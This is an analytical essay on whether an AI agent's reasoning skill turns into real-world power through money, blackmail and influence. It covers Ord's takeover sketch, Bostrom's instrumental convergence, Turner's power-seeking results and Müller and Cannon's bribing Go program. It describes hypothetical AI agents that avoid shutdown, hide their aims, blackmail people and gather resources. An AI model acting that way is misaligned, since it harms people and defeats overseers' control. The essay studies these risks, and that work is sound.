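# Whether instrumental intelligence is enough to bring about outcomes: money, blackmail and influence as levers for an AI agent

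## The question and the ideas it rests on

The Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open since 1859, and Alpöge reportedly found the proof by working with the company's AI model, Claude. By contrast, The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reported that the AI system that runs a shop in San Francisco relies on a company called Andon Labs to sign the lease and employ the staff.

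Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding and carrying out effective means to a given goal, which does not include judging whether the goal is worth having. Proving a theorem and running a shop both require it. Is this skill enough to bring about outcomes in the world? People who cannot do something alone often get others to do it by paying, threatening or persuading them, and an AI system with a phone line or an email account can at least try the same. Would money, threats and influence supply what skill alone lacks?

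### Mathematics as the easy case

Mathematics is about as favourable a setting as instrumental intelligence could have, because somebody else supplies the goal and a computer can check whether a proof reaches it. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every step of an argument, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Six weeks earlier OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had announced that its AI agents had solved at least 372 long-standing problems within weeks. A typical solution took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI had given the agents 4,000 problems and announced no solution to most of them. Even so, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder,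 2026) calls the most advanced AI systems superhuman at solving open mathematical problems, and on this record that seems right.

Almost everything people want done depends on other people liking it, authorizing it or working on it. A mathematical proof is an exception, because its correctness depends on none of these. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the skill behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

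A planner can fail at the wedding in two ways. It can plan badly, booking the hall for the wrong Saturday and forgetting the vegetarians. Or it can plan very well and still fail because the owner of the hall refuses to deal with software, the caterer wants a deposit from a named account holder, and the bride's uncle will not sit where the plan puts him. Better reasoning directly fixes the planning mistakes, but it is much less obvious that a cleverer planner could always get around other people's refusals.

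The contrast between the theorem and the shop illustrates how different the two sorts of task can be, and why a record in one is a poor guide to the other. It does not distinguish between these two kinds of failure. It also involves different models, since Alpöge worked with Claude models that Anthropic keeps for internal use, while the shop runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Agents and their goals

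An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as email, a browser or a payment account. If a boiler breaks down, a chatbot can explain what is probably wrong with it. An agent with the right tools could also write to several heating engineers, compare their quotes, book one and pay the bill, though the engineer would still have to do the repair. After each step, the agent uses the result to choose the next one. For example, it might try another engineer if the first is on holiday or charges twice as much as the others. This loop lets an agent work on something for days without a person directing each step.

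Philosophers divide an agent's goals into final and instrumental ones. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. For example, a woman running for the 5.40 train wants to catch it only because her daughter is playing in a concert at seven. If she learns that the concert is cancelled, she stops running. The usual test for an instrumental goal is whether the agent would drop it if it no longer served the further purpose. This test does not always give a clear answer. Going to the concert may itself serve a further goal, such as being a good parent, and people are often unsure which of their own goals are final.

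An AI agent can be said to have a goal if its actions tend towards a certain result in varied circumstances, and if knowing that result helps people predict its actions. The agent doesn't need to have feelings or desires. Often a person has typed the goal in. It is harder to establish whether training has also given the agent goals that nobody typed in.

### Almost any goal, and much the same means

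Two ideas about goals recur throughout the debate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, gave both their standard form. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where lines at right angles are orthogonal, and a point's position along one axis does not determine its position along the other. For example, the skill a locksmith uses to open a jammed door would be just as useful to a burglar, and improving that skill does not make a person more honest.

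The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple system to represent, or the goal of being stupid. The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how common each would be among the systems people build. It also allows for a clever agent that has a trivial goal but understands ethics. Such an agent might write an excellent exam paper in moral philosophy and then go back to making paperclips, because nothing it wrote influenced what it did. Some philosophers doubt that a mind could be intelligent in the full sense, able to reflect on anything, and yet never reflect on its own goals. Much of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means.

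Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals call for the same means. Three strangers might move to the same city, one to study the cello, one to open a bakery and one to look after a sick brother. All three would soon look for a room, a phone number and a bank account, and someone could predict this without knowing why they came.

In Bostrom's own example, as Understanding AI recounts it, an AI agent is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, to get as much computing power as possible. The final goal is harmless, and all the damage comes from the means. A proof did arrive in 2026 without such damage, but this is only weak evidence against Bostrom. To make his point about goals, he assumes an agent that can rearrange planets, which no existing system can do.

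That assumption matters when people treat the proof as a warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of AI safety, described the Riemann hypothesis as the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. The proof is evidence of very great reasoning skill. Concluding that the AI is dangerous also requires assuming that such skill turns into control over things and people, and a proof in Lean is not evidence for or against that.

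Money and influence would help with nearly any goal, so they are convergent means if anything is. This gives us reason to expect that a capable agent would find them worth having, whatever its final goal, but not that it could get them or that they would work once it had them.

### Three ways to get people to act

An AI agent can do a good deal by acting on other computers, but for most other things it needs people to act. A lever is a means of getting them to do so, and the three considered here are payment, threats and influence.

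Payment is the simplest lever. A family going on holiday gives the teenager next door £20 to feed the cat. The teenager doesn't have to like the cat or care about the family, as long as the money makes the job worth the trouble. For this to work, the family must have the £20, a way to hand it over, and a neighbour who trusts them to do so.

A threat works by making it worse to refuse. It requires leverage, which is a hold over someone that can make them worse off if they refuse a demand. A landlord who can decline to renew a lease has leverage over a tenant who complains about the damp, even if neither of them mentions it. Blackmail is the narrower act of demanding something under threat of revealing damaging information. A waiter who has seen a colleague take money from the till, and demands the colleague's Saturday shifts in exchange for keeping quiet, is a blackmailer. For the threat to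 work, the waiter needs the secret, a manager who would care about it, and a colleague who has not already confessed.

Influence means changing what people believe, want or do without paying or threatening them. It includes honest argument, as when a friend talks a smoker into quitting, and deception, as when a caller pretends to be from the bank and gets a pensioner to read out a password. Influence requires access to the person and usually some trust, but it needs no money or secrets, so it seems the natural lever for a system that produces language.

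In practice, the levers work in combination. The promise of a good job next year is a future payment, so the person has to be persuaded that it will come. A threat from a stranger works only on a person who believes it. Breaking into a computer and having authority can both be mistaken for levers, but they are different. Breaking into a computer may be extremely useful to an agent, but it acts on a machine, and the agent still has to use the money or secrets it gains to move a person before anything happens outside the computer. Shop staff follow a manager's instructions largely because the manager has the backing of an employer and a contract, and a new manager has that backing from the first morning, before persuading anybody. Authority is part of power, which is the ability to bring about outcomes from a given position and depends on resources, authority and allies as well as on skill.

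### Acting without a body

Some accounts of AI catastrophe rely heavily on money, blackmail and influence. A system that exists only as software needs some way to affect the physical world, and one answer is that it would act through people. The philosopher Toby Ord gave this answer in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice*. Ord considers it a misconception that an AI system would need robots to seize control. He argues that words, pictures and sounds would be enough, because Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan won control of large parts of the world by convincing millions of others to fight for them. In the takeover he sketches, the system uses stolen money, blackmail and propaganda.

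The historical comparison shows that a person can direct enormous physical force without being physically strong. It is less clear how much of this carries over to software, because those rulers had parties, armies and states to act on their words, and an agent with an email account starts with none of them. Ord acknowledged in 2020 that no AI system of the time could do any of the things in the sketch, and offered it as a plausible pathway for a much more intelligent system.

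If software can reliably get people to act for it, keeping AI systems away from robots and weapons gives little protection, and it becomes more important to monitor their access to payment accounts and private correspondence. Otherwise, even a brilliant system might still depend on the goodwill of the people who keep it running. The same question matters on a smaller scale, because it affects whether an AI agent could run a profitable business or defraud a pensioner.

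### Ability and motive

Whether an AI agent could influence people is a separate question from whether it would try, and it must be both able and willing before it can bring about an outcome this way. A neighbour with the spare key won't burgle the house if he has no wish to, and a dismissed employee with a grudge can't use his old account to do damage once his password is cancelled.

Ord's essay begins with motive. Developers train some AI agents by rewarding them for certain results, and Ord argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent of this sort would have reason to avoid being switched off, to gather resources and to hide both aims from people who might interfere, since all of this would help it to go on collecting reward. The essay then turns to how such an agent might succeed. A reader could accept the account of motive and still think the agent would fail, or reject it and still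 worry about what the agent is able to do. This is because the motive can come from a human being, such as a swindler who tells an AI agent to empty pensioners' accounts.

The question is about ability, but experiments do not always separate ability from motive. If an AI model refuses to write a blackmail message in a test, the refusal does not show how effective its message could have been. If the model writes one, researchers learn that it will do so and can judge how well the message is written, but they do not learn whether a real person would have given in.

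## Intelligence as knowledge, as reaching goals, and as power

Whether intelligence is enough to bring about outcomes depends partly on what the word means, and people use it in at least three senses. It can mean knowing a lot and reasoning well about it, as with someone who wins the pub quiz every week. It can also mean being good at reaching goals, as with someone who can get a refund from any airline. People easily start using the word to mean power, usually without noticing, as when they call a man intelligent because he gets what he wants.

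If intelligence means knowledge, it is fairly obviously not enough to bring about outcomes. A person can read many books on negotiation and still fail to get a discount on a used car. If intelligence means power, the claim that it is enough is trivially true by definition. The question is open only if intelligence means skill at reaching goals. It therefore matters a good deal whether an argument switches between these meanings, as the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the usual argument for AI catastrophe does.

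### Knowledge and abstract reasoning

In 1921 the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge a person has. Lewis Terman, who adapted the first modern intelligence test for Americans, defined it as the ability to think abstractly. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) criticize both definitions in *Universal Intelligence*. They ask whether knowledge alone would make a library intelligent, and they require that an agent be able to use what it knows for some purpose. They object that Terman's definition leaves abstract thinking undefined.

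Both definitions are reasonable. Psychologists still distinguish the knowledge and skills a person has built up from a more flexible ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, and an adolescent may match an adult in the flexible ability while knowing much less. Both knowledge and flexible ability are useful for getting things done. But neither Henmon's nor Terman's definition implies that an extremely intelligent person will accomplish anything.

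### Reaching goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter collected definitions from psychologists and drew on their common features to define intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a shorter definition in *Human Compatible* (2019), where a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Russell's definition does not require breadth, which is central to Legg and Hutter's, so under his a program that plays superb chess and does nothing else could count as very intelligent.

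They then turned the definition into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment supplies an observation and a reward, a number showing how well things are going, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

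The measure adds up how well the agent does in every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which is simply a rule for choosing the next action from everything the agent has seen and done so far.
- μ is an environment, which is a rule that fixes the odds of what the agent will see next and how much reward it will get.
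- E is the set of all environments whose odds a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaging over chance.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
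- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the result, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one that takes 3 bits to describe and a more complicated one that takes 5. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that expects a reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complicated one scores about 0.119. An agent with those two results swapped scores about 0.053. Doing well in simple environments counts for more, and an agent needs to do well in a great many environments to score highly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would get a very low score because chess is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many.

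The reward comes from outside the agent, and the formula does not account for whether the agent thinks the reward is worth having. Υ therefore measures instrumental intelligence across a wide range of environments. It does not measure the ability to reflect on goals, which many people would include in general intelligence.

It also measures expected success, and Legg and Hutter use an example to show why. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks the player to say yes or no. The player gets the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible person is saying yes. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A very dim player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and live. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice given what the player knew, so the survivor was just lucky.

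Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and offer the measure as a definition of intelligence, leaving practical tests for later. The weighting is more controversial. They base it on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, and argue that a good measure should on average reward agents for following that principle. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of the razor. The weighting is certainly an odd way to measure how well an agent gets things done among people. A rental market or a general election would take an enormously long program to describe, so its weight would be close to zero, and an agent could have a very high Υ while being very bad at dealing with landlords.

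In the formula, the agent is only a rule for choosing actions, so its bank balance, job title and friends all belong to the environment. Every agent faces the same set of environments, so starting out rich doesn't raise an agent's score.

### The Stalin objection

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalled being asked what intelligence is. He answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin not far behind. Patel wrote that the same definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived, and he concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power.

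He considered falling back on a narrower definition of intelligence, something like skill with abstract concepts. But by that definition, the most intelligent people, such as physicists, are clearly not the most powerful.

This seems right as a criticism of how people talk, because many people who write about AI treat "better at reaching goals" and "more powerful" as the same thing.

But the point fails as an objection to Legg and Hutter's definition, because they compare agents across the same set of environments. Stalin's record comes from one environment, in which he came to head a state with a secret police. To compare his intelligence with a Lisbon fishmonger's in their sense, we would have to know how each would have done in the other's position.

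The table illustrates the point with invented numbers. Each cell gives the chance that an agent, skilled or unskilled and starting rich or poor, opens a restaurant and keeps it going for a year.

| | Starts rich | Starts poor |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled agent | 90% | 30% |
| Unskilled agent | 60% | 5% |

Differences in intelligence show up within a column, where both agents have the same starting point. The skilled agent does better whether both are rich (90% against 60%) or both are poor (30% against 5%). Differences in power show up within a row, where the same agent has different starting points. Money takes the skilled agent from 30% to 90%.

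The Stalin objection compares a ruler who has an army with a physicist who has an office. They differ in both skill and resources, like the unskilled rich agent (60%) and the skilled poor one (30%) in the table. The rich agent's higher figure doesn't show that it is more skilled, since the unskilled agent does worse than the skilled one when both have the same amount of money. We see only one cell of the table for each real person, but even the whole table would not show how much of the gap comes from money alone, because that depends on the order of the changes. If the skilled poor agent gets the money first and then loses its skill, the money adds 60 points and the loss of skill subtracts 30. If it loses its skill first, that subtracts 25 points and the money then adds 55.

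Stalin's rise is some evidence of skill, at least at intrigue. He was a shoemaker's son from a small town in Georgia, and he rose further than thousands of others who started in much the same place. But the evidence is weak because it is a single career. A reader who answered Patel made this point, arguing that history happened once and that other driven people could easily have ended up leading the Soviet Union.

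The rise exposes a weakness in the table, which treats the starting point as fixed. A skilled agent that starts poor may be able to get rich first. If it has a 50% chance of doing so before it opens the restaurant, its overall chance of success goes from 30% to 60%, the same as for the unskilled agent that was rich from the start. So the definitions can be kept separate even though the things they describe are closely connected, and how often skill leads to position is an empirical question.

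### Authority, trust and the replies to Patel

Patel answers that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work with you, and much less from brilliant scheming. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives its president a lot of authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading here because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning. In the table's terms, both players in a game of Go are in the same column, so skill mostly decides who wins.

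He also distinguishes the power of individuals from that of groups. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but a Britain with many people like him could build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and thinks this more likely than a single AI outthinking the world. He argues that training AI systems on tasks such as coding makes them smarter in a way that has little to do with power, though he does not deny that an AI system could have a politician's skills.

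This is a useful correction, but authority and trust depend partly on skill. Trump had to win elections to get his authority, and people can be better or worse at winning elections. Patel does give us good reason to doubt that this is the same skill as proving theorems.

The people who replied to him mostly questioned the link between skill and power. One asked whether Trump would be more effective with ten more IQ points, and whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. The second is the better question. Almost everyone would answer no, so some intelligence is necessary, but that doesn't establish that more always helps. Similarly, bus drivers need to pass an eye test, but the one with the sharpest eyesight is not usually the best driver. Another reader bet that ten extra points would have made Trump much worse at gaining power, because he would have stopped to think. How closely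 measured intelligence correlates with success is an empirical question, and these two readers offered only guesses.

A more serious reply is that people are too alike for the comparison to tell us much. If all the cars on a road have a top speed between 110 and 120 miles an hour, who reaches the airport first will depend almost entirely on traffic. Top speed would matter much more if one of the vehicles were a bicycle. The reader suggested that the right comparison for a superintelligence might be between humans and lions. The reply blocks the inference from "physicists don't run the world" to "a superintelligence wouldn't either", but it gives no positive reason to think that a superintelligence would run the world. The comparison with lions is also flawed, because lions had nothing like the passwords, courts and off switches that people can use against an AI.

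Several readers used Patel's point about groups against him. An AI system can run as thousands of copies that share what they learn, so a single system is already something like a firm or a small society. One reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that also carried Patel's essay, added that people have to pool their abilities because a great physicist may be an idiot about politics. An AI system might have both kinds of understanding, with thousands of instances working together. If that is right, Patel's evidence about groups also applies to a single AI system, and the example of one poor inventor shouldn't reassure us about it. In practice, however well the copies planned a business, they would still need somebody to sign the lease, and a bank that didn't know them would have no more reason to trust a thousand copies than one.

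Another reader suggested that software might gain trust more easily, and imagined an election in which only one candidate could talk to every voter individually, which would be an enormous advantage. Somebody else answered that reaching people is easier than being accountable to them, and that there is still no good way to prove that a particular person approved what an AI agent did. Both could be right, since a person may enjoy talking to an AI agent and still want to know who is behind it before lending it money.

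An ability to reach goals is not limited to the goals a person already has. Legg and Hutter give the agent its goal through the reward. This answers one last complaint about the definition, from a reader who thought it absurd to rate the physicist Edward Witten low as a novelist just because he has never had the goal of writing a novel. His rating would depend on how good his novel would be if he set out to write one.

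### Capability and power

In April 2025, a year before Patel's essay, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor proposed in *AI as Normal Technology* dropping the word "intelligence" from the debate and talking about capability and power instead. Capability is what a system can do, and power is the ability to modify one's environment. They describe the usual worry about AI as a two-step chain in which increasing capabilities give AI systems more power, and that power leads to people losing control.

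People could intervene at each step. Those who worry about superintelligence tend to think that nobody can stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they work on alignment, making sure that a powerful system does not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and want to prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power through measures such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and limiting each system's access to what it needs for its task. In the restaurant table, this would mean letting the agent's skill increase without limit while keeping it in the poor column.

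Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is historical. People today are biologically very similar to their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful, because they have better knowledge, tools and technology. This is good evidence that power can grow enormously without any change in inborn intelligence. It is weaker evidence that intelligence matters little, since people had to invent the tools, and no other species did. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected AI to far surpass human performance in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, but by the end of 2026 mathematics had become a large exception. The distinction between capability and power still holds, because a system can be superhuman at proofs without controlling any money.

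Their own account of how organizations adopt technology raises a harder problem for them. They argue that a system has to perform reliably in minor jobs before anyone lets it make important decisions. This is meant to reassure, and the requirement probably does keep out obviously erratic systems. But it also gives a capable system a way to gain power without theft, threats or scheming. A company gives an agent the small invoices, the agent handles them perfectly for six months, and the company gives it the large ones. The agent has moved from the poor column towards the rich one by doing its job well, with the approval of everyone involved.

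### Power that nobody uses

Defining power as the ability to modify one's environment is slightly too broad, because it includes unintended effects. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that modern humans can alter the planet's climate, but for most of the time that people have been warming it, they did not mean to. To judge whether an agent can bring about outcomes, we need a definition that includes the agent's goals.

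Bertrand Russell supplied one in 1938, when he defined power as the production of intended effects. This rules out the toddler, but taken literally it also rules out anyone who isn't producing an effect at the moment. A shareholder with 51% of the votes who has never attended a meeting would have no power over the company. The political scientist Robert Dahl avoided this problem in 1957 by defining power in terms of what a person can do: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. *Power and Luck* (2012) quotes the political philosopher Brian Barry, who likewise defined power as an ability, in his case the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction one desires. The shareholder has that ability even when not using it.

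Barry's "otherwise" also separates power from luck. A farmer who wants rain and gets it has changed nothing. This is one more reason not to infer power from a list of successes, or a lack of power from their absence. An AI agent that holds the password to a company's payroll has power over the payroll even if it has never used the password, but a record of its actions would not show that power.

Dahl's definition is about power over another person. The social psychologist Pratto (2020) argues for starting instead with power as a combination of what a party is capable of and what its environment makes possible. A locksmith's skill, for example, is of little use where there are no locked doors. Her account fits the restaurant table well, because the chance in each cell depends on both the row and the column.

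### An exact measure of position

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula that is nearly the reverse of Legg and Hutter's. Legg and Hutter compare agents by averaging over environments, whereas Turner and colleagues compare positions within one environment. They imagine a perfect agent in each position and average over the goals it might have.

Their setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves from state to state, and the current state and the agent's action fix the odds of where it goes next. A goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state. The power of a state s is then:

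POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over goals R, of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total reward that the best policy would collect from s under the goal R. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward one step away is worth γ times as much as the same reward now. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for being in s. The factor at the front turns the total into roughly a reward per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

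Suppose each room in a building has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent locked in one room gets 1/2 on average. If it can choose between staying there and moving permanently to a second room, it will pick the better one, and the better of two random draws averages 2/3. With nine rooms to choose from, all within one step, the average is 9/10. The average rises even though the agent's intelligence stays the same, because with more rooms available, one of them will probably suit whatever goal it turns out to have. Money helps an agent in much the same way, by giving it more options.

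This formalizes the idea that an unused ability is still power. The nine-room agent has a POWER of 9/10 before it takes a step.

The exactness depends on strong idealisations. The agent always chooses the best action, the model has a finite number of states, and the agent knows which one it is in. Turner and colleagues note that in most real tasks the agent cannot see all the relevant facts, and that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. The answer also depends on which goals are averaged. If the only goal included is sitting in the locked room, that room has as much power as any state can. Other people appear only as part of the environment, so the formula does not capture a shopkeeper who raises prices after noticing that the customer is desperate. The paper's main theorems concern which actions are best for most goals, and Turner and colleagues say that these do not prove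 that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

The assumption of a perfect agent causes the most trouble for anyone interested in skill, as an example from Turner and colleagues shows. You could buy the winning lottery ticket this afternoon, and a perfect agent would. But it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery, because you don't know which ticket will win.

They therefore give a second version of the measure, which replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows about. Their example is a small world with five final destinations. Going left leads to a choice of two, both easy to reach. Going right leads to three, but two of those are nearly impossible to find because only one action out of an astronomically large number leads to each. With rewards drawn at random as before, an agent that acts blindly from the start can expect a reward of 1/2. One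 that knows how to reach the three easy destinations can expect 3/4, and one that can find all five can expect 5/6. All three agents start in the same place, so the differences in expected reward come entirely from skill.

The example also shows that agents can disagree about which position is better and both be right. For an agent that can't find the hidden actions, going left is worth 2/3 and going right only 1/2. For the perfect agent, which can find them, going left is still worth 2/3, but going right is worth 3/4. People who expect a superintelligence to find surprising routes to power are in effect assuming that the real world contains many such hidden actions. Patel, who attributes power to authority and trust, is in effect assuming that most routes to power depend on other people.

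## Müller and Cannon's argument that instrumental intelligence is not enough

An agent can use a hidden route to power only if it can think of it. A chess program will never try to bribe its opponent, however well it plays, because it has information only about the board. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that an AI system able to consider bribery would also be able to consider whether its goal was worth pursuing. If so, the usual argument for AI catastrophe has a problem, because it assumes a system that can think about everything except its own goal.

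### One word with two meanings

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the usual argument as two premises and a conclusion:

- Premise 1, the singularity claim: people could realistically come to build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
- Premise 2, the orthogonality thesis: however intelligent an agent is, it could have any goals at all.
- Conclusion: such an AI would be an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

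The reasoning behind the singularity claim goes back to I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. People would find it hard to control something so much more intelligent than themselves, and under the orthogonality thesis it might have almost any goal.

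Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if interpreted properly, but that the premises then use "intelligence" in different senses, so the conclusion doesn't follow. It would be the same mistake to reason that a large table can seat twelve, that page 40 of the annual report has a large table, and that page 40 can therefore seat twelve.

Müller and Cannon argue that the singularity claim requires general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence. A superintelligence by definition greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains, and people can reflect on their goals. In the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which Legg and Hutter's measure also captures.

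One could reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so whatever is true of instrumental intelligence must be true of a superintelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part of the mind. This seems right, since a car's engine can take it to Leeds or over a cliff equally well, but we can't infer that a car with a driver is equally likely to go either way. To repair the argument, its defenders need one sense of "intelligence" that makes both premises true.

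### General intelligence in both premises

Müller and Cannon think the orthogonality thesis is hard to believe if it also covers general intelligence. A man brought up to count grains of sand could one day wonder why he was doing it and take up something else. People weigh conflicting goals against each other, and some change their goals for ethical reasons. A mind far more intelligent than ours ought to be able to do the same.

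Müller and Cannon consider four ways to resist this argument. Intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, or able to but never do so. They might also reflect but never revise their goals, or revise them but fail to act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reject all four, arguing that people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

This conclusion is hasty, because the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Humans show that an intelligent agent can reconsider its goals, but there could still be other intelligent agents that never do. Müller and Cannon could more plausibly claim that a generally intelligent agent would probably reconsider a pointless or monstrous goal. That would make catastrophe less likely, but it would not make the argument for catastrophe invalid.

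The argument can also work with a weaker premise. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the premise that great skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This is much harder to deny than the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence. It supports a more modest conclusion, that developers should not be extremely confident in advance that a very capable agent will lack dangerous aims.

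Müller and Cannon also ask whether an extra assumption could save the strong thesis. One candidate is relativism. If no goal is better than any other, a superintelligence would have nothing to discover by reflecting. They reply that anyone who relies on relativism should say so and defend it, and that a warning about extinction would then only express the speaker's own ethics. Another candidate is that an AI system might see what is right and have no motivation to do it. Kant thought that greater rationality brings moral motivation with it, and Hume denied this. Müller and Cannon want an argument that such a system is possible and dangerous, and they note that the orthogonality thesis would then be unnecessary. This is a large concession, because a system that could understand morality perfectly and ignore it would give us much the same reason to worry as before.

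### Instrumental intelligence in both premises

The other repair is to suppose that a superintelligence needs only instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon point out that superhuman instrumental systems of a sort already exist. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero beat the best human players but pose no threat. This raises the question of what would have to change before such a program became dangerous.

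The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a computer whose goal is to play chess as well as possible. After improving itself, it works out that it would play better with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and a guarantee of its own survival. It might also study its opponents' psychology, or conclude that killing everyone is the safest way to protect its results. Müller and Cannon observe that the computer becomes dangerous only when it stops considering chess moves and starts considering the wider world.

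They call this stepping outside a frame. The term comes from the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI research. Müller explains in *Philosophy of AI* that the original problem was how a system could update its beliefs after an action without listing everything that had stayed the same. If a robot moves the kettle, it should not have to check that the walls are still yellow. The broader problem is how to tell what is relevant. People are fairly good at this. An adult playing chess with a small child may notice that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. She may also notice smoke from the kitchen and stop playing.

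Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier has orders and looks for good ways to carry them out while staying alive. His problem stays the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, because events on one part of the field change what matters on another. She may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. Müller and Cannon think that describing both as "problem solving" leaves out what the general is doing.

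The example shows that there is more than one kind of skill, but the general still uses her flexibility to pursue a goal that somebody else gave her. She decides which hills to defend, and she may do it brilliantly without ever asking whether her country should be at war. So she is a good example of wide competence combined with an unexamined final goal, the combination that Müller and Cannon doubt.

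### The Go program and the bribe

Their best-known example is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, massively improved version of AlphaGo with the goal of winning at Go. They say that, on the usual account of AI risk, the program can work out that it would win if it bribed its human opponent, so it should rob a bank to get the money. It can also work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that world domination would improve its chances.

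The program supposedly cannot think that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that it should avoid stabbing its opponent because that would hurt her, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. If the program can realize that bribery is relevant to its task, they see no reason why it could not have these ethical thoughts too.

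Just noticing that a bribe would work requires general intelligence, if general intelligence means breadth. It takes knowing that a person is choosing the other side's moves, that she could lose on purpose, and that she might want money more than the win. It also takes some idea of where to find money and whether she would keep quiet. Because none of this is knowledge about Go, a program that takes in board positions and puts out legal moves could become a thousand times better at its job without ever offering a bribe. Müller and Cannon are therefore right that a game-playing program does not acquire general intelligence, in that sense, just by getting better at the game.

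The answer is different if general intelligence also includes judging one's final goals. The program doesn't need to ask whether winning is worthwhile to predict that the opponent will take the money. It would even benefit from understanding honour and knowing that many people admire superior play and despise bribery, because some players would be insulted by the offer and report it. A confidence trickster uses the same sort of knowledge about his victims to decide whom to approach.

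This suggests a less arbitrary line, between predicting what will happen and deciding what to want. A few of Müller and Cannon's supposedly inaccessible thoughts fall on the prediction side, including the thoughts that keeping promises is better than breaking them and that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. Acting on either would often help a program whose only goal was to win at Go. Keeping promises would help because people stop dealing with a partner who cheats them.

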